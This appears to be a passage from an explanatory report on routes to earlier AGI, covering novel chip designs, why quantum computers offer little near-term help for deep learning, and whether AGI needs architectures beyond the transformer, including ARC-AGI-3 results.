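An analogue in-memory chip does arithmetic inside the memory. It stores each weight as the conductance of a cell in a grid, meaning how easily current flows through the cell. The chip applies the input numbers as voltages along the rows. The current through each cell equals voltage times conductance, so each cell multiplies an input by a weight, and the currents flowing into each column add together. The grid can therefore multiply the inputs by a whole matrix of weights at once without moving the weights.

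*3D-NAND-CIM* (2026), a project with funding from the American defence research agency DARPA, describes a flash-based design with 4.8 million weights per square millimetre. At that density, a trillion weights would fit on about three standard wafers, not counting other circuits. High density doesn't guarantee that such a chip could run a leading model accurately, and most tests have used much smaller models. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes that earlier analogue work on large language models stopped at 1 to 3 billion weights.

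Analogue cells vary from one to the next, their conductance drifts, and the converters between digital numbers and voltages use space and energy. A finished model can tolerate some error because engineers calibrate the chip once and then leave the weights alone. Training makes millions of tiny corrections to the weights, which errors in the cells can swamp. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) calls broadly applicable analogue training an open problem. One promising approach is to multiply matrices in analogue circuits and update the weights digitally.

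Other designers give up reprogramming altogether. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) proposes analogue hardware built for a single model, and the company Taalas already hard-wires models into digital chips. Such a chip can be very efficient, but it can't train a new model, and it loses much of its value when a better model appears.

### Light, spikes and noise

Photonic chips represent numbers by the strength or phase of light. Optical components change the light in proportion to the model's weights, and detectors add up the results. In 2025 the American company Lightmatter reported that its photonic processor ran ResNet, an image classifier, and BERT, a small language model from 2018, with accuracy close to that of electronic chips. The processor did 65.5 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per watt. Epoch AI lists up to 1.4 trillion per watt for the H100, an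 electronic chip from 2022. Light is also hard to store, so the weights stay in electronic memory and the chip has to convert signals between electronic and optical form. Training a large model would also require constant weight updates and more precision. Optical links between chips look more promising in the near term, because they directly address the movement of data.

Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells. Each artificial neuron sits next to its own memory and sends a signal, or spike, only when its input passes a threshold, so inactive parts of the chip use little energy. Researchers adapted a language model with 370 million weights to Intel's Loihi 2 chip and in 2025 reported up to three times the throughput of a transformer on a small Nvidia chip, with half the energy. The results were preliminary, and the model was thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. Training is difficult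 because the standard method measures how a slight change in each weight would affect the error, and when a neuron can only fire or stay silent, a slight change often has no effect. Researchers have workarounds, but they usually still train the networks on ordinary chips. Most large models also keep many of their units active, so they would lose much of the energy saving that spikes offer.

Thermodynamic computers use random electrical noise to compute. An engineer sets the connections in a circuit so that its fluctuations follow a chosen probability distribution, and each reading is a random sample from that distribution. In 2025 the company Normal Computing published results from an eight-cell circuit that drew random samples and inverted small matrices. Another company, Extropic, projected energy savings of about ten-thousandfold on a simple image benchmark, but it based this figure on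 an analysis of a proposed design rather than measurements on a full-scale chip. Current language models mainly perform large, fairly exact matrix multiplications, so developers would need a different kind of model to benefit from thermodynamic hardware. Nobody has shown that such a model would match a transformer at scale.

### From the laboratory to the data centre

Designing a chip takes about 18 months, according to Shafiq and Biewer, but AI tools could shorten this. Nvidia says that adapting its library of standard circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months, and that one of its tools now does this overnight. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, expects the whole design cycle to shrink to weeks. Factories would still need months to make the chips. A design that requires a new material or process would also have to wait while engineers develop that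 material or process and increase the share of chips that work.

A new chip loses some of its advantage while it waits for mass production. Suppose a prototype performs ten times as well per dollar as the best chip on sale today, and mass production takes five years. If ordinary chips improve by 49% a year, they will be 7.3 times as good by then, and the new chip will be only 1.4 times as good as they are. At the older rate of 32%, it would still be 2.5 times as good. An inventor who keeps improving the design during those five years would preserve more of the lead.

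Software is another obstacle. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, even when other ideas are better. For example, the basic method for training neural networks existed by the 1980s, but the networks became widely used only after researchers ran them on graphics chips built for video games. Developers have since spent years fitting their models and software to those chips. A new chip that runs the same software can sell quickly, but the maker of a chip that needs its own kind of model must first persuade researchers to develop that model on hardware few people own.

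Ma and Patterson compare two ways to bring processors closer to memory. Placing small processors directly on memory chips provides 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt, but programmers must divide a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely interact. Putting the processors on a separate chip nearby provides only 2 to 5 times the usual bandwidth per watt, but allows pieces about a thousand times larger. They prefer the second arrangement for data centres. OpenAI is also staying with conventional technology for Jalapeño, its first custom inference chip. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) claims more work per unit of power and faster responses, though these results come from the company's own tests.

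### What a better chip would be worth in months

Suppose arithmetic is half the cost of computing, and memory, networking and the rest are the other half. A new chip that made arithmetic ten times cheaper would cut the total cost from 1 to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, so a dollar would buy 1/0.55 = 1.8 times as much computing. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, the rule for one-time gains gives a saving of log(1.8) / log(15) = 0.22 years, or less than three months. Even free arithmetic would save only about three months, because the other half of the cost would remain.

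| Arithmetic's share of total cost | Total gain if arithmetic becomes ten times cheaper | AGI arrives sooner by |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3x | 1 month |
| 50% | 1.8x | 3 months |
| 90% | 5.3x | 7 months |
| 100% | 10x | 10 months |

This assumes that money is the limit. Where electricity is the limit, efficiency matters more than price. With systems ten times more efficient, a training run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 0.6 gigawatts instead of 6. The largest sites already have more than 0.6 gigawatts, though the developer would still have to obtain the chips.

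Chip price-performance improves by 49% a year, which accounts for only about a quarter of the fivefold yearly growth in training compute, on a logarithmic scale. If performance per dollar doubled every year instead, effective compute would grow twentyfold a year rather than fifteenfold, and the remaining wait for AGI would be about a tenth shorter. If chips stopped improving altogether, the wait would be about 17% longer, provided developers kept raising their spending as before.

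Chips would matter more once spending slows. In the scenario where compute grows by only 50% a year from 2029 and algorithms still become three times as efficient, doubling chip price-performance every year would cut the remaining wait by about a sixth. If chips stopped improving, the wait would be more than a third longer.

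## Could quantum computers bring AGI sooner?

Quantum computers can solve a few kinds of problem far faster than ordinary computers, but nobody has shown that training or running large AI models is one of them. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues, 2025) concludes that, on current hardware trends and without a breakthrough, quantum computers won't matter much in the next decade or two for deep learning, the method behind today's AI.

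### What a quantum computer does differently

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a superposition of both, described by two numbers called amplitudes. Squaring the size of each amplitude gives the probability of measuring that value, so a qubit with amplitudes of 0.6 for 0 and 0.8 for 1 has a 36% chance of giving 0 and a 64% chance of giving 1. A group of n qubits has 2^n amplitudes, one for each string of n bits. Fifty qubits therefore have about a quadrillion amplitudes, and a single operation can change them all.

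Measuring the 50 qubits gives one string of 50 bits, chosen at random according to the probabilities, and destroys the superposition. A program that tried a quadrillion answers in parallel and then measured would therefore do no better than guessing. To do better, the programmer has to use interference. Amplitudes can be negative as well as positive, so different routes to a wrong answer can cancel out while routes to the right answer add up.

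The largest gains come from problems whose structure makes this cancellation possible, and researchers have found few such problems. The best established are code-breaking and simulating quantum systems such as molecules. A quantum computer can also run any ordinary program, but much more slowly than an ordinary chip.

Quantum computers could factor large numbers far faster than conventional ones, which would break some widely used codes. Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, estimate that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take trillions of years on a conventional supercomputer and hours on a quantum computer. This speed-up is exponential, which means it can turn N steps into roughly log N. Other speed-ups are only quadratic. Grover's algorithm, for example, finds an item in an unsorted list of N items in about √N steps. A quadratic speed-up reduces a million steps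 to a thousand, while an exponential one reduces them to about 20.

### Why fewer steps can still take longer

Each step on a quantum computer is slow and expensive. Gundlach and colleagues compared how much computing one dollar buys in one second on quantum and ordinary computers. IBM charges about $1.60 a second for a processor with 27 qubits. Such processors run at around 2 million operations a second, and correcting their errors would slow them down about a hundredfold. That leaves roughly 10^4 reliable operations for the dollar, or 10^5 if several qubits work in parallel. The same dollar rents about a thousand H100 chips for one second, and they do about 10^18 operations, which is about 10^13 (ten trillion) times as many. A factor of 10^3 comes from the quantum computer's slower operations, 10^2 from error correction, and 10^8 from the number of operations that ordinary chips do in parallel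 for the same money.

A quantum algorithm must save enough steps to make up for this. For Grover's search, the two machines break even when

10^13 × √N = N, which gives N = 10^26

AI developers do run searches, such as for the best hyperparameters, which are the settings people choose before training begins. But the largest hyperparameter search that Gundlach and colleagues knew of ran only several hundred experiments. They also give a threshold of 10^24 for this case, which is just as far out of reach. Grover's algorithm also fails easily when repeating a test can give a different result, as often happens with training runs.

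Even a search large enough for a quantum computer to match a classical one would take too long. It needs 10^13 consecutive steps, which would take about 16 years at 20,000 reliable operations a second, even if each step were a single operation. In a hyperparameter search, each step would involve a whole training run.

Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in AI, has a similar problem. Multiplying two N-by-N matrices by the standard method takes about N³ steps, and a quantum method takes about N², or more if the result has to be precise. The break-even point is

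10^13 × N² = N³, which gives N = 10^13

Llama 3.1 405B has matrices about 16,000 numbers wide. At that size, the quantum method saves a factor of 16,000 but loses a factor of 10^13, so the multiplication would cost about 600 million times as much. A matrix of the break-even size would have 10^26 entries, a hundred trillion times the number of weights in a trillion-weight model.

The same calculation gives break-even sizes for other tasks, including attention, the step in which a language model compares the tokens in a text with one another.

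| Task | Ordinary steps | Quantum steps | Break-even size | Typical size in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | N | √N | 10^26 items | hundreds of experiments |
| Matrix multiplication | N³ | N² | 10^13 numbers wide | about 16,000 |
| Attention | N² | N^1.5 | 10^26 tokens | hundreds of thousands |
| A task with an exponential speed-up | N | log N | 5 × 10^14 items | 10^13 tokens of training data |

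Only the exponential speed-up comes close to being practical. It would break even on data sets about 50 times the size of today's largest, a scale developers could conceivably reach.

The figure of 10^13 is rough and depends on what companies charge for early machines. Mass production could make quantum computers much cheaper. But even if it removed the entire 10^8 disadvantage in parallel work per dollar, matrices would still have to be 100,000 numbers wide, six times as wide as Llama's. The comparison also favors quantum computers, because it counts each basic quantum operation as a whole arithmetic operation, which normally takes many of them. When Gundlach and colleagues varied their assumptions about costs and rates of progress, quantum multiplication of ordinary dense matrices almost never became worthwhile before 2050.

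These estimates are based on superconducting qubits, the type that Google and IBM use. Trapped ions make fewer errors, but current machines are about a thousand times slower and more expensive. Quantum computers that use light might be much faster, though too little is known about them for a firm estimate.

### Getting data in and answers out

Most quantum algorithms with an exponential speed-up assume that the data is already available in superposition. If the computer first has to read N items one by one, loading them takes N steps, and the exponential speed-up is lost.

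Quantum random access memory (QRAM), a proposed solution, would let a quantum computer look up many stored items at once, in superposition. In the leading design, each request passes through a branching tree of switches. For N stored items, only a small number of switches, growing roughly with log N, need to be active. However, the tree still contains about N switches, and correcting errors in all of them would take work proportional to N. Without error correction, errors could limit some algorithms to about a trillion items, which is fewer than current training sets contain and far below the break-even size for an exponential speed-up.

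The best-known algorithm that would benefit from QRAM is HHL, named after Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd. It solves systems of linear equations of the form Ax = b, where A is a matrix, b is a list of known numbers, and x is the list of N unknowns. Many statistical methods rely on such equations. HHL takes time that grows with log N, but this advantage holds only if

- the computer can load b quickly;
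- nearly all the entries in A are zero;
- small errors in b don't cause large errors in x;
- the user doesn't need all of x.

The last condition is a serious problem for training. HHL produces x as the amplitudes of a quantum state, and each measurement reveals only a little about them. Reading out all N values takes at least about N steps. A user who needs only a single summary number can avoid this, but training has to produce the full set of weights.

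The matrix A must also not be too simple. In 2019 the computer scientist Ewin Tang published an algorithm for ordinary computers that recommends products to customers, a task on which a quantum algorithm had seemed exponentially faster. The data for such tasks is often "low-rank", which means a few patterns, such as a liking for comedies, explain most of it. If an ordinary computer can sample the data in the right way, it can exploit these patterns too. Researchers call this dequantization, and it has removed the exponential advantage of several quantum algorithms for machine learning.

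Preparing training data is a more promising use. Developers group similar documents to remove duplicates and select useful examples. A quantum version of this grouping could be exponentially faster in the number of documents, if the data forms clear groups and somebody builds a working QRAM. If data preparation takes 5% of the compute that goes into a model, eliminating that compute would bring AGI forward by about a week, by the rule for one-time gains. The benefit could be larger if faster grouping also helped developers choose better data.

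### Quantum neural networks

Researchers are also trying to build neural networks out of quantum operations. They run a sequence of operations with adjustable settings and measure the result. An ordinary computer then changes the settings to reduce the error, and the process repeats. Small versions already run on today's quantum computers.

Larger quantum networks are difficult to train because of "barren plateaus". Training is guided by a slope, which measures how much a slight change in a setting affects the error. In many quantum networks, this slope shrinks exponentially as qubits are added. Measurement results are random, so detecting a slope of size s takes about 1/s² repetitions. If the slope halves with each added qubit, a 50-qubit network needs about 10^30 repetitions for a single adjustment.

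Some designs avoid these plateaus, but an ordinary computer can often simulate them efficiently. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026) gives the example of quantum convolutional networks, which borrow their structure from image-recognition networks. The slopes in these quantum networks shrink more slowly, but ordinary computers can simulate the networks using some measurements of the data.

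Tomašev and colleagues are still hopeful about the long run. A quantum computer with good error correction could run an existing neural network, and developers could then add quantum operations and continue training. The network should be at least as capable as before, though each step would be slow and expensive. In 2025, researchers demonstrated a quantum model that is easy to train and produces outputs that ordinary computers are believed unable to reproduce efficiently, but it has no practical use yet.

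Theory may be a poor guide to what quantum neural networks can do. Researchers discovered by experiment how well ordinary neural networks work, and they still can't fully explain it. Quantum networks might surprise them too, but testing this properly requires much larger quantum computers.

### An exponential saving in memory

*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to load data without QRAM, called quantum oracle sketching. The quantum computer receives random samples one at a time, uses each to adjust its operations slightly, and then discards it.

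Suppose there are N yes-or-no questions, and each sample is a random question with its answer. When the answer is yes, the computer rotates the amplitude for that question by a small angle, πN/M, where M is the total number of samples. Each question comes up about M/N times, so the rotations for a "yes" question add up to about π, which reverses the sign of its amplitude. The amplitudes for "no" questions stay the same. Together, the small rotations have the same effect as one lookup of all N answers in superposition. An algorithm that needs Q such lookups requires a number of samples proportional to N × Q².

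Zhao and colleagues proved that this gives quantum computers an exponential advantage in memory on three tasks: solving linear equations, sorting items into two classes, and dimension reduction, which summarises many measurements in a few numbers. For linear equations with N unknowns, the number of qubits grows only as a power of log N. An ordinary computer with memory of up to about N^0.99 can't match the result from the same number of samples, even with unlimited time. The proof assumes only that quantum mechanics is correct. It shows that ordinary computers need this much memory on data constructed to be difficult, so they may need less on a particular real data set.

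The researchers simulated the method on ordinary computers, using film reviews and measurements of gene activity in blood cells. The quantum method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits, which are error-corrected qubits built from many physical ones. To match its performance, ordinary methods that process data as it arrives had to store about ten thousand times as many numbers, and methods that store the data set needed about a million times as many. The researchers predicted these results from mathematical guarantees rather than by simulating complete 60-qubit programs.

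The quantum computer's memory saving is exponential, but the memory it saves costs little. A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, which take up 240 megabytes at four bytes each and fit in an ordinary phone. The quantum computer also saves no reading time, because it still has to read every sample. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer with enough memory may be faster in practice.

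The tasks are also far simpler than training a language model. A linear classifier for film reviews gives each word a weight and adds up the weights to decide whether a review is positive. A language model has many layers with nonlinear steps between them, and the proof doesn't cover training all the weights in those layers.

Tomašev and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the proof, warn that slow data loading could remain a barrier to practical use. They do imagine a module with fewer than 300 logical qubits that could work alongside a language model and record everything that passes through the model. Users could ask the module only certain kinds of question, and only a limited number of times.

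Many of the researchers behind the proof have a stake in quantum computing. Several work at Google Quantum AI, which builds quantum computers, and two list the company Oratomic as an affiliation. These commercial interests are more of a concern for the researchers' predictions of how useful the method will be than for the proof itself, which other mathematicians can check.

### The case for quantum AI

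Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum laboratory and helped write the proof, is among the most optimistic. He and Maria Spiropulu, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology who co-founded a quantum networking company, argue that the laws of physics determine which computations are possible. Quantum operations are the most powerful known to physicists, so Neven and Spiropulu expect the most advanced AI to use them eventually.

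Their boldest claim about training is that a quantum algorithm could train certain very wide and deep networks in about n + t × log(n) steps, where n is the number of training examples and t is the number of passes through the data. They estimate that ordinary training takes about t × n² steps, because the number of weights usually grows in line with the number of examples. For one pass through a trillion examples, the quantum method would take about a trillion steps instead of 10^24, nearly all of them to load the data.

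Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge that this requires QRAM and that nobody knows how to build one that is both reliable and fast enough. Gundlach and colleagues add that the algorithm gives a trained network's predictions, but apparently not weights that an ordinary computer could use. The algorithm also requires data that meets the conditions for HHL. Its inventors confirmed that a collection of handwritten digits does, but it is unclear whether other data does.

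Even optimists such as Spiropulu and Neven predict that AI will have become quantum AI only by around the middle of the century, a hundred years after the field began. If AGI arrives around 2030, as forecasters on Metaculus expect, quantum computers will have contributed little to it. They could matter more if it arrives closer to 2050, the median forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.

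Spiropulu and Neven also suggest that consciousness may depend on quantum processes in the brain. If human thinking depended on them too, AGI might require quantum hardware. The evidence for this is very weak. They mention early, unpublished data in which isotopes of xenon, an anaesthetic gas, differed in the strength of their effects. Their proposal is about consciousness and free will rather than cognitive work, much of which ordinary chips can already do.

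In *Mind the gaps*, Eisert and Preskill (2025) are optimistic about quantum computing but much more cautious about its value for AI. They consider the prospects for a useful advantage in machine learning largely unknown. Quantum algorithms usually exploit clear structure in a problem, while machine-learning data is noisy and has little obvious structure. Eisert and Preskill see some signs that quantum computers could speed up the training of certain ordinary networks, but they think Grover's algorithm probably won't be valuable for many decades. They also complained that researchers had proved advantages in learning only for hand-picked examples. A few months later, Preskill co-wrote a proof with Zhao and colleagues that partly answers this complaint, since the quantum method works on any data that meets its conditions. But the method's main advantage is in memory, and AI developers mostly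 need more speed.

### How far the hardware has come

At the end of 2025, the best quantum computers had roughly one hundred to a few hundred physical qubits and could carry out fewer than 10,000 two-qubit operations in a computation. By some estimates, a broadly useful machine would need to carry out about 10^12, a hundred million times as many. The main obstacle is errors. On the leading machines, fewer than 0.5% of two-qubit operations go wrong, and on some the rate is close to 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, a computation with thousands of operations will probably contain several errors.

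Error correction spreads the information in one logical qubit over many physical qubits and repeatedly checks them for mistakes. For the surface code, a common method, Eisert and Preskill give the approximate error rate of a logical operation as

logical error rate = 0.1 × (physical error rate / 0.01)^((d + 1)/2)

The code's "distance", d, measures how many errors it can withstand, and a logical qubit needs about d² physical qubits plus helper qubits. If physical operations fail 0.1% of the time, a distance of 19 gives an error rate of 10^-11, low enough to run 1,000 logical qubits for 100 million steps. Each logical qubit would need roughly 1,000 physical ones, so the machine would need about a million physical qubits.

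Google has shown that the principle works. It stored one logical qubit through millions of rounds of checking, and the error rate halved each time the distance rose, from 3 to 5 and from 5 to 7. This was only a memory, and useful machines also have to compute with logical qubits. Other teams have done so on a small scale, with 48 logical qubits made from 280 neutral atoms and 12 made from 56 trapped ions. But they checked for errors only a few times and threw away runs in which they found any. Almost every run of a long computation would contain an error, so this approach doesn't scale up.

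Better error-correcting codes could reduce the number of physical qubits needed. One recent design stores 12 logical qubits in 144 physical ones, not counting the extra qubits used to check for errors. A surface code of the same distance would store one logical qubit in that number. The design requires connections between distant qubits, which are easier to make with movable atoms than with fixed circuits. By some estimates, codes of this kind could cut the number of physical qubits by orders of magnitude.

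In July 2026, Tomašev and colleagues described quantum hardware as still on its way to the early stage of error-corrected computing. AI is helping with error correction. Google's AlphaQubit, for example, uses a neural network to work out which errors have occurred, and a later version does this in under a microsecond. Researchers also use AI to search for better error-correcting codes. Over the next few years, AI may therefore speed up quantum computing more than quantum computing speeds up AI.

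### Indirect routes through science

Quantum computers are well suited to simulating molecules and materials, because these obey quantum mechanics too. Tomašev and colleagues suspect that the first practical benefit to AI will be training data from such simulations. Ordinary computers often can't accurately calculate how strongly interacting electrons behave, and experiments can be difficult too. A quantum computer could calculate some examples, and an ordinary AI model could learn from them and predict the rest. The quantum computer needs only a short description of a molecule to start a simulation, so it doesn't have to read a huge data set.

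Such data would make AI better at chemistry and materials science but would do little for most of the skills that AGI requires, such as planning a project or learning a new job. Human chemists work without quantum simulations, so an AI system doesn't need these simulations to match them.

Better materials could eventually improve the chips and power supplies that AI depends on. Spiropulu and Neven hope that quantum simulations will help engineers design new superconductors and fusion reactors. Eisert and Preskill expect the first benefits in basic physics and later ones in chemistry. They warn that some industrial uses may need larger machines than anyone can build soon. Ordinary methods already handle many chemical problems well, so quantum computers would be useful for a fairly small set of difficult cases. After a successful simulation, chemists would still have to make the material, and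 a chip that used it would take as long to reach mass production as any other new design.

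## Does AGI need a new architecture?

Nearly all leading language models use the transformer, an architecture that researchers at Google published in 2017. If transformers can reach AGI with more compute and better training, a new architecture would only make AGI arrive sooner. Otherwise, AGI has to wait until someone invents an architecture that can reach it.

### How a transformer works

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets a token collect information from the tokens before it. The layer calculates three shorter lists from every token, known as its query, key and value. To find out how much token i should draw on an earlier token j, the layer multiplies i's query by j's key, entry by entry, then adds up the products and scales the sum. This gives a score s(i, j). The layer then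 converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / [exp(s(i, 1)) + … + exp(s(i, i))]

Token i receives the average of the values, weighted in this way. In "Anna lent Ben her keys because he had lost his", most of the weight for "he" can go to "Ben". A small network then processes each token separately, and the next layer repeats both steps.

The model scores every token against all the earlier ones, so 1,000 tokens require about 500,000 scores and 2,000 tokens about 2 million. The computation needed for attention therefore grows with the square of the text's length. While writing, the model also has to keep the keys and values of the whole text in memory. The transformer's big advantage is in training, when a chip can process all the tokens of a text at once. Its main predecessor, the LSTM (long short-term memory) network, kept a fixed-size summary of the text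 and processed tokens one at a time, which left much of the hardware idle.

### What the critics think is missing

A model's weights stop changing when training ends. The model can use anything in its context, the text it is currently working with, but a correction it receives today won't improve its work next month unless someone saves the correction and supplies it again. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that in 2025 a panel of 24 researchers listed continual learning among the abilities current systems lack, along with long-term planning, causal reasoning and memory of particular events.

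Transformers also need far more data than people do. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, while a child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks text is the wrong material to learn from. He argues that a system can't act sensibly unless it can predict what its actions will do, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). This requires a "world model", which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and a possible action, so that the system can compare plans before it acts. LeCun wants to train world models on images, video, audio and scientific data, and his company AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to try. He also thinks systems should be safe by design rather than through later fine-tuning, according to a transcript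 in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, has a different objection. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. A model trained on millions of programming problems may be very skilled without being intelligent in this sense, and may fail on a problem unlike any of them. More training gives it more skills but doesn't necessarily make it quicker to learn the next one.

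Many researchers shared these doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which convened the panel, also surveyed 475 AI researchers, and 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*. AAAI (2025) published its report in March, when reasoning models were only about six months old, so the survey is poor evidence of what researchers believe now. The question was also about scaling, not architecture, so someone could answer "unlikely" and still expect a transformer to reach AGI after a few new ideas about training.

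### The case for current methods

Developers have already found some of those ideas. In 2024 they began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, which didn't require a new architecture. This improved results on some science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

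Supporters of current methods expect them to keep improving without a new architecture. A model can write notes to a file and read them the next day, which gives it a lasting memory without changing its weights. Where its grasp of physics is weak, it can write and run a simulation. It may also need less data for a new job once it has trained on thousands of others. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which would take years to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow a rapid, AI-driven acceleration in AI progress but probably not stop it.

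Notes are a weak substitute for some kinds of learning, though. Nobody becomes fluent in Russian just by consulting a grammar book. A sufficiently capable model with enough notes might do nearly as well as one that really learns, but the notes would have to capture skills that people often can't put into words.

### What ARC-AGI-3 shows

ARC-AGI-3 tests some of this directly. Its small turn-based games come without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all of them. Scores depend on the number of actions as well as success, because Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns.

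Scores rose quickly in 2026. On the standard version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 30.16%, and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%. Laboratories publish little about their designs, so outsiders can't be sure how closely these models follow the original transformer.

Astra also scored much higher, 99.9%, with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that presents the game to the model and carries out its moves. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes, while the Provider Adapter also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can continue. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the cost as about $26,000 for the Standard run and $19,000 for the Provider Adapter run. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

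The widely quoted comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol therefore mixes two tests, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. Better memory also helps Sol, whose score tripled when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a similar jump for Opus 5, but this is a developer's unverified result for its own product.

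Better memory raised Astra's score by 37 percentage points without any change to the model. This is good evidence that ordinary software can close a gap that might look like a fundamental weakness.

Astra also learned quickly. With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected even successful AI systems to explore more than people do. In a separate test where Astra could run code, it wrote models of the games, used them to plan, and checked their predictions against what happened. These count as world models in LeCun's sense, though the worlds are very simple. In April he said that almost no AI agents could predict the outcomes of their actions, a claim that now looks too strong.

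Unlike most jobs, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which is one reason ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra to be AGI. The games are also too short to show whether a model could improve at a job over several months. Chollet's objection is now much weaker, but the objection about continual learning remains almost entirely unanswered.

### The main candidates

Some proposed replacements for the transformer would make it cheaper, and others would give it abilities it may lack.

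**State-space models** return to the idea of a running summary. The model keeps a fixed-size list of numbers, the state, and updates it with each token:

new state = A × old state + B × token

In Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, the values A and B, which control how the model updates its fixed-size state, depend on the token, so the model can keep important information and drop the rest. The computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, while attention's grows with the square of the length. But the state can't hold every number in a long telephone directory, so many developers build hybrids that retain some attention layers. In 2024 researchers at Nvidia compared models with 8 billion weights, trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Their hybrid beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average, and they predicted that it could generate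 text up to eight times as fast.

Hybrids have also worked at much larger scale. AI21 Labs' Jamba 1.5 Large has 398 billion weights, and MiniMax-01, which uses a related method called linear attention, has 456 billion. However, MiniMax returned to full attention for its later model M2, because linear attention, though it takes less computing, had done worse on complex reasoning.

**Diffusion language models** learn to fill in tokens blanked out at random. To write, they start with a blank passage and fill in many tokens at a time over several rounds, so they don't have to work from left to right. LLaDA, a diffusion model from 2025 with 8 billion weights, performed about as well as a Llama 3 model of the same size, and Ant Group later extended the approach to 100 billion weights. The main gain is speed. Inception Labs reported over 1,000 tokens a second on H100 chips for its Mercury coding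 models, up to ten times as fast as speed-optimised conventional models of similar quality. Diffusion models can also learn more from repeated passes through the same text, which would help if data ran short, but they need extra compute to do it.

**Looped models**, also called recurrent-depth models, run the same layers several times for each token, so they can do more computation on a hard problem without generating more text. Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained one with 3.5 billion weights in 2025 and found that additional loops improved its reasoning. ByteDance's Ouro models, with up to 2.6 billion weights, matched conventional models of up to 12 billion on many tests. Using fewer weights saves a lot of memory but less arithmetic, because running a layer four times takes four times as many operations as running it once.

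**JEPA**, the joint embedding predictive architecture, is LeCun's approach to building world models. Much of what happens in a video is unpredictable, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. A JEPA therefore converts the video into compact descriptions and learns to predict the description of a missing part rather than its pixels. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) had about 1.2 billion weights and was trained on over a million hours of video. After training on another 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple pick-and-place movements in laboratories that weren't in its training data. It doesn't write code or do office work, so nobody can measure its gain over a language model. It is also built from transformers, so LeCun's disagreement with the rest of the industry is mostly about what a model should learn from and predict.

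**Continual-learning methods** update some of the weights while the model is in use. This can cause "catastrophic forgetting", because the same weights store many skills and a change that teaches the model something new can damage what it already knows. In 2025 researchers at Meta took a model with about a billion weights and updated only the small part of its memory most relevant to each new fact. Its score on an older set of questions then fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they updated all the weights. Google's Hope, also from 2025, has parts that update at different speeds. With 1.3 billion weights, it did somewhat better on average than a transformer of the same size. These are early results from small models, and learning a list of facts is much easier than learning a profession.

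### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Past improvements give some idea of how much a new architecture could help. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much training compute different models needed to reach the same performance.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C. They assumed that

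C = k × log(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared models within three Llama families. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six. Small errors in k matter a great deal in this formula. One Llama family implied fourfold progress and another twentyfold, and the full range was 1 to 50.

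The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, threefold a year, comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and other researchers. It covers language models from 2012 to 2023 and counts only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds much faster progress, 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

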